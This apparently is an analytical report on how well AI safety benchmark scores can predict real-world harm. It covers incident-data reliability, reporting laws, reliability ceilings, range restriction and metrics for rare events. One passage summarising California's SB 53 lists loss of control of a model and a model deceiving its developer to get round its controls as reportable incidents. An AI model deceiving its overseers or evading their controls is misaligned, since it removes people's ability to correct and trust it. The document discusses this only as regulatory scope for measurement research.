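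The type of report also affects how well harm is measured. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* checks a widely used list of security risks against 6,639 incidents. Three language models independently classified each incident. The paper reports that harms such as discrimination and deepfakes are measured less reliably than security flaws. The harm reports consisted of only 342 news summaries.

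These studies suggest a moderate amount of labelling error. Calculating a ceiling requires the reliability of each model's total, which none of them gives, and errors in single entries partly cancel out in that total when a model has many entries. Agreement also does not show how many reports are missing, since two editors could agree on every entry in a database that lacked nearly all the harm.

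### What reporting laws will add

A law can force companies to disclose events that would never reach a newspaper. How much this helps depends on which events the law covers and who can see the reports.

The EU AI Act requires "serious incidents" to be reported. These include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reports are due within 2 days for disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other incidents. The requirement applies to companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems, and to providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

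California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models and is narrower. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

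Developers must report this kind of deception even if it harms nobody. They have 15 days to report an incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

These reports could be valuable for investigating a particular failure, but they will probably be of little use for checking benchmarks. Most developers should have no critical safety incidents to report in most years, and counts that are all zero cannot be correlated with benchmark scores. Outside researchers also may not see the reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Californian and New York laws do not require public disclosure, and that EU reports go to different authorities with no mandate to combine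 or publish them. None of these reporting duties provides a count of how often people use each model.

US rules for driverless cars offer a more useful pattern. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes that meet listed conditions if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Nobody has to decide first whether the software was at fault, which removes one of the filters. The threshold is low enough to produce hundreds of reports a year, and researchers can estimate the miles driven. An equivalent rule for chatbots might require companies to report any listed injury that a user suffers soon after a conversation on a related subject, and to report the number of such conversations. These injuries would be much harder to identify than crashes, and identifying them would raise serious privacy problems.

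### Complaints, labelled traffic and trials

User complaints can reveal failures that a company's software doesn't detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. These were service failures that may not have harmed anyone, but the figure suggests that automated monitoring alone would miss many failures.

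Complaints also miss some harms, because the user has to notice the problem, blame the model and find somewhere to report it. Someone who receives dangerously wrong medical advice may believe it. A fraudster who gets a convincing phishing message from a model has no reason to complain, and the victim is unlikely to know which model wrote it. A company can divide the number of complaints by the number of conversations to get a rate, but these rates are hard to compare if one company has a prominent feedback button and another has a web form that few people find.

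Labelled production traffic avoids much of this problem because the company can examine a sample of all conversations, whether or not anyone complained. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The misbehaviour rates that Williams and colleagues tried to predict come from the same kind of labelling. These rates are divided by a known number of users or conversations, so growth in use does not by itself raise them.

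A labelled rate measures behaviour, not injury. It can't show whether someone followed bad advice, and it misses harm that emerges only from many conversations that each look harmless. When the behaviour is rare, a slightly stricter judge can change the rate as much as a real improvement in the model would. The company usually also decides which categories to label, so two companies' rates may measure different things.

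Controlled trials come closest to measuring an effect on people. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use a model and others to use a different one or none, then compare what the groups believe or do. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the model caused it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence and manipulation. For harms such as scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, they find well-documented cases but limited systematic data on prevalence and severity. Researchers can't ethically run a trial that exposes people to blackmail, and a trial of a dangerous capability has to stop well short of the harmful act.

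Trials are also limited by their size. If a model causes serious harm in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a trial in which 2,000 people each hold one conversation would almost certainly include no cases. A benchmark study across 20 models would also need at least 20 groups of participants. Trials are therefore better suited to testing whether a particular behaviour leads to harm than to ranking many models. For example, researchers could use a trial to test whether responses that a judge labels as manipulative change people's decisions, which would help establish whether the rate of such responses is relevant to real-world harm.

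### Why agreement with a proxy may not carry over to harm

A benchmark can correlate with a proxy, and the proxy with harm, without the benchmark correlating with harm. If the first two correlations are *a* and *b*, a short proof gives the range of possible values for the correlation between the benchmark and harm.

Put the benchmark scores, the proxy and harm on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then use the proxy to predict each of the other two with a straight line:

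benchmark = *a* × proxy + benchmark remainder

harm = *b* × proxy + harm remainder

The remainders are the parts that the proxy can't predict, so they have no correlation with it. Their variances are 1 − *a*² and 1 − *b*². On these scales, the correlation between the benchmark and harm equals their covariance, which has two parts: *ab*, from the proxy, and the covariance between the remainders. The terms that pair the proxy with a remainder are zero. Since the correlation between the remainders must lie between −1 and 1, their covariance can't exceed the product of their standard deviations in either direction. The correlation between the benchmark and harm therefore lies within

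*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, this is 0.30 ± 0.69, a range of −0.39 to 0.99. The benchmark could measure harm almost perfectly, or models that do worse on it could tend to cause less harm. The table keeps *a* at 0.6 and varies the proxy's correlation with harm.

| Proxy and harm (*b*) | Lowest possible correlation between benchmark and harm | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
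| 0.30 | −0.58 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.82 |

If a benchmark has a positive correlation *a* with a proxy, and the proxy has a positive correlation *b* with harm, the benchmark is certain to correlate positively with harm only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. When *a* is 0.6, *b* must be above 0.8, which is a demanding standard for an incident count.

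Criterion deficiency could make a benchmark's correlation with total harm negative. Suppose the record covers only harm in English, while harm in other languages is unrelated to it and has three times the variance. The record then has a correlation of 0.5 with total harm. If the benchmark has a correlation of 0.6 with the record, and the rest of its variation is unrelated to harm in other languages, its correlation with total harm is 0.30. But some developers may train their models to refuse benchmark-style English prompts and neglect other languages. Their models would have low unsafe rates on the test and cause a lot of harm that the record leaves out. If this gave the part of the benchmark's variation unrelated to the record a correlation of −0.5 with harm in other languages, the benchmark's correlation with total harm would be about −0.05, even though its correlation with the record would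 still be 0.6.

The simple product *ab* is correct only if the two remainders are uncorrelated, meaning that once the proxy is known, the benchmark adds nothing to a linear prediction of harm. This might be roughly true of a benchmark whose designers wrote every item from entries in an incident database and later compared its scores with that database. The assumption is strange for a benchmark that tries to measure harm directly.

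Spearman's correction instead assumes that the proxy is harm plus independent error. The benchmark and the proxy are then correlated only through harm, so the correlation between the benchmark and harm is *a* ÷ *b*. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, the product gives 0.15 and the division gives 0.60, while the full range runs from −0.68 to 0.98. The benchmark can therefore look nearly useless or fairly good, depending on an assumption that cannot be checked from the two correlations alone.

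In practice, *b* is unknown because nobody can observe all the harm, but comparing proxies with each other can put an upper limit on *b*. Brown's *Evaluating Criterion*, a textbook chapter, cites a review of many studies of job performance in which objective measures, such as output, correlated at only 0.389 with subjective measures, such as supervisors' ratings, even after correction for measurement error. By the same inequality, the two kinds of measure can't both correlate above 0.83 with true performance. If two records of AI harm correlated at 0.1 across models, at least one of them would have a correlation with harm of 0.74 or less.

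Two records may agree only because they depend on the same newspapers. SIOP recommends using several criteria when no single one is adequate. For a safety benchmark, the most informative set would be records that fail in different ways, such as labelled traffic from the company, complaints to an outside body and a trial of the behaviour. Reporting the benchmark's relation to each record separately also avoids the need to decide how many complaints equal one injury.

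## How to estimate a ceiling

Each record of harm has its own reliability, so a benchmark has a different ceiling for each record that researchers compare it with. Estimating a ceiling takes five steps:

1. Fix the unit of analysis.
2. List the sources of error in the benchmark and in the record.
3. Estimate the reliability of each, usually by measuring more than once.
4. Multiply the two reliabilities and take the square root.
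5. Attach a range of uncertainty.

If the unit of analysis is the model, a researcher needs each judge's overall rate for each model, because two judges may agree on 90% of individual conversations and still rank 20 similar models very differently.

### Deciding what counts as error

On a test of school science, the small open model Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 percentage points higher than Qwen2-1.5B when the prompt contained no worked examples. With two examples, Qwen2-1.5B scored 16.6 points higher. Li and Ni, who ran this comparison, point out that averaging the two settings would put Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hide the reversal.

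Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding which features of a test to average over. A feature is a source of error if it is not part of the reported result's description and its versions are interchangeable, like the exact wording of the instructions. If the feature is in the description, as in "two-shot accuracy", it is part of what the test measures, and each setting needs its own analysis. Li and Ni advise making this decision before looking at the data. In doubtful cases they keep the settings separate, because separating them wrongly loses only some precision.

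For a safety benchmark, the judge is usually the hardest source of variation to classify as error or as part of the true score. If a claim is about the unsafe rate according to one particular judge, that judge's consistent quirks are part of the true score. They don't reduce the benchmark's reliability, but they probably reduce its true correlation with harm. If the claim is about the unsafe rate in general, judges are interchangeable, so disagreement between them is error and lowers the ceiling. The choice doesn't change the observed correlation, only whether a researcher attributes a low correlation to noise or to the benchmark's validity.

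### Measuring the reliability of a harm record

**Repeated labels** show how much error comes from the judge. Suppose three judges each label the same sample of conversations from 20 models, which gives three rates per model. The intraclass correlation compares two quantities:

- within = the average variance of the three rates for the same model
- between = three times the variance of the models' average rates

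If the judges' rates were pure noise, the within and between values would be about equal. The reliability of the three-judge average is 1 − (within ÷ between). If within is 10 and between is 50, the reliability is 0.80 for the average and 0.57 for a single judge's rate. If the rates are roughly bell-shaped, the 95% interval for the 0.80 is about 0.58 to 0.91.

This formula counts a judge's general strictness as error, even though adding the same amount to every model's rate doesn't change a correlation. When every judge labels every model, a two-way intraclass correlation can remove these shifts.

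The ratings also need to come from different judges. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), which pooled studies of workplace ratings, found that agreement between raters was always lower than the consistency of a single rater. Similarly, running one language model twice over the same conversations shows how much its ratings vary at random, but not the quirks that both runs share.

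**Split halves** capture the luck of which conversations entered the sample. A researcher divides each model's conversations at random into two halves, computes a rate for each half, and correlates the halves across models. The result is too low for the full record, because each half contains only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this:

reliability of *k* measurements = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

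Here *r* is the reliability of one measurement. The formula works because averaging *k* measurements divides the error variance by *k* but doesn't change the variance of the true values. If the two halves correlate at 0.22, the full record has a reliability of 2 × 0.22 ÷ 1.22, or 0.36. The formula holds only if the added data resemble the existing data, so it can't predict the effect of adding a new type of complaint.

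The correlation from a single split depends on chance. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They randomly divided the people into groups of 12 and 13, repeated this 20 times, and averaged the correlations before applying the formula.

**Separate time windows** also capture changes in users, events and reporting. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of supermarket cashiers, whose scanning speeds in different weeks correlated at 0.80 on average. A four-week composite had a reliability of 0.95, close to the 0.94 given by the Spearman–Brown formula.

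A model's rate of flagged conversations is likely to be less steady than scanning speeds, and its week-to-week variation may not all be error. If a company adds a new safeguard in March, the difference between February and April is real. That difference could be treated as noise in a study of the model's harm over its whole lifetime, but not in a study of its current harm.

### Working out the reliability of incident counts

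Researchers can't rerun a year of incidents to measure how much the counts vary by chance, but they can estimate this variation from the counts themselves. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

Suppose nine equally used models have 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 8 incidents. The mean is 4 and the variance is 6.25. Chance accounts for about 4 of the 6.25, which leaves 2.25 for differences in the models' true expected counts:

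reliability = 2.25 ÷ (2.25 + 4) = 0.36

This figure improves with exposure, the amount of use in which incidents can occur. Doubling exposure doubles every expected incident count, which quadruples the variance from real differences but only doubles the variance from chance. The table shows how exposure affects the ceiling for a benchmark with a reliability of 0.80.

| Exposure | Mean count | Reliability of the counts | Ceiling |
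|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| × 2 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| × 4 | 16 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| × 7 | 28 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| × 16 | 64 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes about seven times the exposure. Waiting seven years is impractical because developers replace their models long before that. Better detection could raise reliability as much if it caught seven times as many events of the same kind. Including milder events would also increase the count, but the record would then measure something different.

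The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. Incidents may come in clusters, for instance because journalists who have covered one failure look for others by the same model. If clustering raised the variance from chance to 1.5 times the mean, chance would account for 6 of the 6.25, and the reliability would be only 0.04. Unequal use is also a problem, because the most popular models have the most incidents and the formula includes this in the real differences between models. Researchers with usage data should instead use incident rates and subtract the average noise variance of those rates, which for each model is roughly its count divided by the square of its exposure.

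### Measuring the reliability of a benchmark

Researchers can rerun a benchmark as often as their budget allows. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) reran eight Norwegian safety scenarios in *When No Benchmark Exists*. In each scenario, one language model, the auditor, plays a user and probes the model under test. A judge then grades the conversation, and the grades are combined into a score from 0 to 100.

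With models that had normal safety training, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, while an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. The 0.9 understates the error because the nine runs are among the ten they are compared with, and that overlap alone would produce a ninefold drop. If the runs are independent, a ten-run average is typically about 2.8 points from the score that unlimited runs would give, and a difference between two such averages is off by about 4 points. Gautam and colleagues use the tool to detect differences of 5 to 20 points, so ten runs are enough for the larger differences but may not be for the smallest.

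Reruns miss the error that comes from the choice of items. A model with a true unsafe rate of 15% on a 200-item benchmark has a standard error of

√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) = 2.5 percentage points

The error variance is therefore about 6.4. If the scores of a varied group of models have a variance of 100, this source alone would limit reliability to about 0.94. For a group of similar models whose scores have a variance of 16, the limit would be 0.60. These limits are somewhat too low when every model answers the same items, because a set that is hard for all of them mostly lowers their scores together. To avoid this problem, a researcher can split the items at random into halves, correlate the models' scores on the two halves, and apply the Spearman–Brown formula.

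Swapping the judge or the auditor tests the rest of the procedure. Gautam and colleagues measured how strongly each part affected the score using partial eta-squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside the effects of the others. The values were 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These shares have different bases, so they need not add up to 1. They argue that much of the disagreement between reliable judges is about how high scores are overall, which cancels out when comparing models. Disagreement between auditors doesn't cancel in the same way, because different auditors draw out different behaviour.

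Some judges are poor substitutes for others. The smallest judge tested gave a pass or a minor label to 44% of the failures that a much larger judge labelled serious. Two larger local judges did so for about 10% of them. Including the smallest judge in a reliability estimate would make the benchmark look noisier than it is with a competent judge.

### Splitting the error by source

Researchers can estimate several sources of error at once with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. They test every model under every combination of conditions, such as benchmark, judge and scaffold, and estimate how much of the variance in the results comes from each. A scaffold is software that adds steps to how a model works, for example by dividing a task among several copies of it.

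A general shift, such as one benchmark being harder than another for every model, doesn't affect how the models compare. Only interactions matter, meaning cases where a change of condition helps some models and hurts others. In the invented example below, the benchmark scores have a total variance of 100.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between models that hold across judges, items and reruns | 60 |
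| Differences that depend on the judge | 20 |
| Differences that depend on the choice of items | 12 |
| Randomness between reruns | 8 |

If the claim is about scores from a specific judge, the first two rows count as real differences and the reliability is 0.80. If it is about scores from any competent judge, only the first row counts and the reliability is 0.60. Averaging over four judges would cut the second row from 20 to 5 and raise the reliability from 0.60 to 60 ÷ 85, or 0.71. Researchers can use this kind of calculation to decide whether to add reruns or judges. Here, extra reruns could remove at most 8 units of error, while extra judges could remove up to 20.

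*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applies the theory to safety tests. It tests six models, both directly and through three scaffolds, on four benchmarks that measure social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The main reliability analysis estimates whether a model's average safety score would hold up if the researcher had chosen other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. It includes only five models because one lacked usable sycophancy results.

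The models' true averages differed little, with an estimated standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the total random variance, so which model looked safest depended heavily on the benchmark. The estimated reliability of the average was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the reliability to 0.51.

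Gringras states that the data are compatible with a reliability of either zero or 0.88, so it would be a mistake to cite this result as near-zero reliability. Five models are too few to settle the question. The estimate also changes with small decisions about the data. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include all six models, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. If benchmark reliability is anywhere from 0 to 0.88 and the harm record's reliability is 0.36, the ceiling is anywhere from 0 to 0.56.

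The figure of 0.25 applies to an average meant to represent safety in general. A single benchmark could be much more reliable, because its disagreements with other benchmarks would count as part of what it measures. However, the analysis does not treat the judge or the question format as a source of error. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching otherwise identical questions between multiple choice and open-ended answers could change scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap is not due to format alone.

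### Ceilings in other fields

Predictions of human opinions have a similar ceiling, because the opinions are noisy. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could achieve with people's average ratings. The method is close to the one for incident counts. It takes the variance of the items' average ratings, subtracts the noise from disagreement between raters, divides the result by the original variance, and takes the square root. Each item's noise is the variance of its ratings divided by the number of ratings.

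Rho-Perfect accounts for differences in how much data each item has. In one collection of film ratings, some films had 5 ratings and others had hundreds. When Cumlin split the raters into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.73. Rho-Perfect predicted 0.72 from one group alone, while a standard intraclass correlation that assumes equal numbers of ratings gave 0.90. Harm records are similarly uneven, since a popular chatbot may have thousands of times as many conversations as a minor one. But Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each, and few safety studies cover 50 models.

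Knowing the ceiling can help distinguish a poor predictor from noisy data. A program that predicts the sound quality of speech recordings had a correlation of 0.87 with listeners' ratings, against a ceiling of 0.95. For recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39, but the ceiling was also lower, at 0.70. Noisy ratings explain part of the drop. The program still fell from 92% of its ceiling to 56%, so it probably handles such recordings badly.

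Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that the ceiling can be higher than the agreement between two human judges. On a well-known set of student essays, agreement between two human markers averaged 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and one automated system reached 0.82 against the markers' average. Uto estimates the ceiling at 0.93, so the system was still below it.

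The Spearman–Brown formula explains the gap. If two markers correlate at 0.75, the average of their marks has a reliability of 0.86, and a perfect predictor of the true mark would correlate with that average at √0.86, or 0.93. Two markers correlate less with each other because both sets of marks contain error that averaging hasn't reduced. A safety benchmark can likewise agree with a panel of judges better than the judges agree with each other. According to Uto, the method is limited because markers who share a bias can make the estimated ceiling too high and because the estimates have no uncertainty intervals.

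### Attaching an interval and deciding whether to correct

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval. The researcher draws a new set of models at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates both reliabilities and the ceiling. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated ceilings forms the interval. The bootstrap is unreliable with very few models because it can only redraw the ones in the study.

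A rough calculation that treats the nine incident counts above as normally distributed gives a reliability between 0 and 0.83. Even if the benchmark's reliability were known to be 0.80, the ceiling could be from 0 to 0.81. If 50 models had counts with the same mean and variance, the reliability would be between about 0.08 and 0.59, and the ceiling between 0.26 and 0.69. Skewed counts would widen both intervals.

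Researchers should compare a benchmark's correlation with the low end of the interval of plausible ceilings if they claim that the benchmark falls short of its ceiling, and with the high end if they claim that it has nearly reached the ceiling.

Under Li and Ni's rule, gated disattenuation, a researcher corrects a correlation only if the reliabilities of both measures are clearly above zero. To check this, the researcher measures every unit several times and tests, at the 10% significance level, whether each measure varies more between units than noise alone would produce. If either measure fails the test, the researcher leaves the correlation uncorrected and reports this.

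With 50 units and three measurements of each, the rule cannot multiply a correlation by more than 2.12. In simulations where both reliabilities were 0.2, it made no correction in 87% of runs with 50 units and 12% of runs with 500. The nine incident counts would fail a comparable test, because if all nine models had the same true rate, chance would produce a spread at least this wide about 13% of the time.

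Declining to correct the correlation is a reasonable result, since it shows that the data can't support a correction. The rule can correct too little when the true correlation is high. In simulations with 50 units and a true correlation of 0.8, it did barely better than no correction, and an alternative that set a minimum value for the reliabilities did clearly better. With plenty of data, the rule corrects substantially. For example, it raised the correlation between two measures of how hard 50,000 training images were to learn from 0.64 to 0.88.

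### Models that never reach the public

Only released models produce outcomes in real use. If developers hold back the models with the worst safety scores, or retrain them until the scores improve, the released models will have similar scores. This is called range restriction, and it lowers the correlation between score and harm even when the underlying relationship stays the same.

Suppose the correlation across all candidate models would be 0.50, and both measures are on scales with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then explain 0.25 of the variance in outcomes and leave 0.75 unexplained. If the spread of scores among released models is half as large, the explained variance falls to a quarter of 0.25, or 0.0625, while the unexplained variance stays at 0.75. The correlation is now

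√(0.0625 ÷ 0.8125) = 0.28

To reverse the calculation, a researcher needs *U*, the standard deviation of the scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among released models:

correlation among all candidates = *r* × *U* ÷ √(1 + *r*² × (*U*² − 1))

With *r* = 0.28 and *U* = 2, the formula gives 0.50. It assumes that the relation is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, and that developers release models based on this score alone. In practice they also consider other tests, cost and competition. Sackett and colleagues find that this indirect selection has much less effect unless the basis for the decision correlates with the score at about 0.70 or more. That could easily happen if a developer relied on the average of two benchmarks and a researcher then studied one of them, because even two unrelated tests each correlate at 0.71 with their equally weighted average.

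The order of the corrections matters. Researchers can estimate the reliability of a harm record only for released models, so they should correct for unreliability first and range restriction second. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.17, the record's reliability is 0.36 and *U* is 2. Dividing by √0.36 gives 0.28, and the range correction then gives 0.51. Reversing the steps would give 0.54.

Whether to correct for range restriction depends on the decision. A customer choosing among released models needs to know how well the benchmark predicts harm within that group, so the lower, uncorrected correlation is the right one. A regulator deciding which models developers may release needs the correlation for all candidates, but may not have the scores of models that developers withheld.

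### A warning from hiring research

Psychologists have corrected validity estimates for hiring tests for decades and still disagree about the results. One disagreement is over the reliability of supervisors' ratings, the usual measure of job performance. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* estimated it at 0.52, and many researchers adopted that figure. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), which pools 132 samples, estimates it at 0.65. The correction divides a test's correlation with the ratings by the square root of their reliability, so it increases the correlation by 39% if reliability is 0.52 and by 24% if it is 0.65.

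The later study also found a reliability of 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers, and advises against using one overall average. Changing the reliability figure changes the estimated validity of assessment centres, where candidates for mostly managerial jobs complete exercises that simulate the work. Without new evidence about how well the centres predict performance, Sackett and colleagues raised their estimate from 0.29 to 0.33 when they replaced a reliability of 0.60 with 0.46, the figure for managers in an early version of the later study. With the published figure of 0.57, the estimate would be about 0.30.

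Researchers disagree more about how to correct for range restriction. An influential 1998 summary estimated the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had been overcorrecting, and put the figure at 0.31. The information needed for a correction usually came from studies that tested job applicants and followed up those hired. But about 80% of the studies in the summaries tested existing employees, most of whom had been hired without the test in question. Sackett and colleagues argue that range restriction is usually small in such studies, so applying the large correction from applicant studies inflated the results. They accept the correction formulas but recommend against correcting without credible data on the spread of applicants' scores.

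Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that there is no compelling evidence that the two kinds of study differ so much. They argue that range restriction may have occurred even when information about it is missing. For mental ability tests, the spread of scores among employees averages around 70% of the spread among applicants. If that ratio applied and employers had selected on the test alone, the formula above would raise 0.31 to about 0.42. Oh and colleagues suggest estimating the spread among applicants from national data, adjusted because applicants for a particular job vary less than the whole workforce.

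Borrowing a correction from a different kind of study can produce large errors, as Sackett and colleagues argue, but making no correction assumes that *U* is 1, as Oh and colleagues point out. Borrowing is probably riskier for safety benchmarks, because models, judges and user populations change within months. Without data on withheld models, a researcher can report the correlation among released models, say that it probably understates the correlation among all candidates, and show how the estimate would change for a few plausible values of *U*.

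## Rare harms and yes-or-no outcomes

The ceiling based on reliabilities suits measures that vary by degree, such as a model's rate of flagged conversations. The outcome of a single conversation is usually yes or no, for example whether the model gave dangerous advice. The most severe outcomes can be yes or no even for a whole model, since most models never cause a death.

The ordinary ceiling is not enough here, for two reasons. First, if a test flags conversations more often than harm occurs, flags and harm can't correlate perfectly, even if both are measured without error. Second, the ceiling assumes that errors are unrelated to true values, but a judge giving yes-or-no labels can only overstate the harm in a harmless conversation and understate it in a harmful one.

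### The largest possible correlation

The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is the phi coefficient. It is the ordinary correlation with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

Suppose harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations and a test flags a larger share, *q*. The covariance is the share of conversations that are both harmful and flagged, minus *pq*. That overlap can't be larger than *p*, so the covariance can't exceed *p* − *pq*, or *p*(1 − *q*). The two standard deviations are √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Dividing the largest covariance by both gives

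largest phi = √(*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (*q*(1 − *p*)))

If harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations and the test flags 5%, phi can't exceed 0.14. The table shows the best case for 100,000 conversations.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 95,000 | 95,000 |

This test catches every harm but has a phi of 0.14. The highest possible phi would be 0.31 if the test flagged 1% of conversations, and would reach 1 only if it flagged exactly 0.1%.

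Using the test's full score instead of a flag does not avoid the problem. If the scores follow a bell curve, their correlation with an outcome that occurs in 0.1% of cases can't exceed about 0.11, even when harm occurs in exactly the conversations with the highest scores.

Phi also depends on how common harm is. A test that flags 90% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones has a phi of 0.75 when 10% of conversations are harmful, but only 0.12 when 0.1% are. Phi measured on a test set full of harmful cases is therefore not a reliable guide to phi in real traffic.

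### Other ways to score a test

*Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) argues that phi is the wrong measure of how strongly two events are related. It uses data from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients (about 1%) died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients (12%). Despite this difference, phi is only 0.23. Cole's coefficient, which divides the covariance by the largest value the two base rates allow, is 0.83.

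According to Pohle and colleagues, phi measures how close two events are to being the same event. It therefore suits a classifier whose flags should match the harmful cases exactly. If a company blocks every flagged conversation, the 4,900 false alarms in the table matter, and a phi of 0.14 is a fair warning. But the same figure would be misleading to an auditor who wants to know whether the test detects harm at all.

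Cole's coefficient equals 1 for the test in the table, but it would also equal 1 for a test that flagged 90% of all conversations, as long as those included every harmful one. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, reject it for this reason. They favour the Peirce score, which is the share of events that a forecaster predicts minus the share of non-events that the forecaster predicts as events. The test in the table scores 0.95, and the one that flags 90% scores 0.10.

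The Peirce score dates from an 1884 dispute about tornado forecasts. John Finley of the US Army had made 2,803 predictions, 96.6% of them correct. Critics pointed out that someone who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts had skill, since he predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes. His Peirce score is 0.52, while the constant forecast scores 0.

When events are rare, this score penalises a miss much more than a false alarm. In the table, one missed harm would count as much as 999 false alarms. Ebert and Milne regard this as a strength, because failing to predict an avalanche is usually worse than predicting one that never comes. But the penalty depends on how rare the event is and not on how severe it is, so missing a rare insult would count as much as missing an equally rare death.

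A test that does well on common harms may also do worse on rare ones. In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, Ferro and Stephenson (2011) compared rainfall forecasts with 6,266 gauge readings from a Scottish weather station. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the share of events correctly forecast fell towards zero. They proposed measures of how quickly forecasts deteriorate as events become rarer, and these measures could also be useful for tests of increasingly severe harm.

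### AUC and wrong labels

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1, however rare harm is, so the AUC can make a test look better than it is when harm is rare. The test in the table has an AUC of 0.98, although 98% of the cases it flags are harmless. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) warns that for very rare events the AUC can settle near 1 and stop distinguishing good models from mediocre ones.

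Wrong labels push the AUC in the other direction, towards 0.5. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derive the size of the effect. Let α be the share of "harm" labels that are wrong and β the share of "no harm" labels that are wrong. Now draw one case with each label at random:

- Both labels are right with probability (1 − α)(1 − β), and the case labelled harmful scores higher with probability AUC.
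- Both labels are wrong with probability αβ, and the chance is 1 − AUC.
- Otherwise one label is wrong, so both cases are really harmful or both harmless, and the chance is one half.

Adding these up gives

AUC against the labels = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β) ÷ 2

A perfect predictor has a true AUC of 1, so its AUC against the labels is 1 − (α + β)/2, which is the ceiling. This assumes that, among harmless cases, high-scoring and low-scoring ones are equally likely to be mislabelled, and that the same is true among harmful cases.

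### A rare harm and an accurate judge

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. A judge catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations (its false-positive rate). In 100,000 conversations, it flags 9 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. The apparent rate is 109 per 100,000, nearly 11 times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags are false. Almost every "no harm" label is correct, so β is close to zero, and a perfect predictor's AUC against the judge's labels is about 1 − 0.92/2, or 0.54.

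Sampling error adds to the difficulty. With 109 flags, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.03, almost as large as the 0.04 difference in AUC between a perfect predictor and random guessing.

The next table varies the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Apparent rate per 100,000 | Share of flags that are false | AUC of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,009 | 99% | 0.50 |
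| 0.1% | 109 | 92% | 0.54 |
| 0.01% | 19 | 53% | 0.74 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10% | 0.95 |

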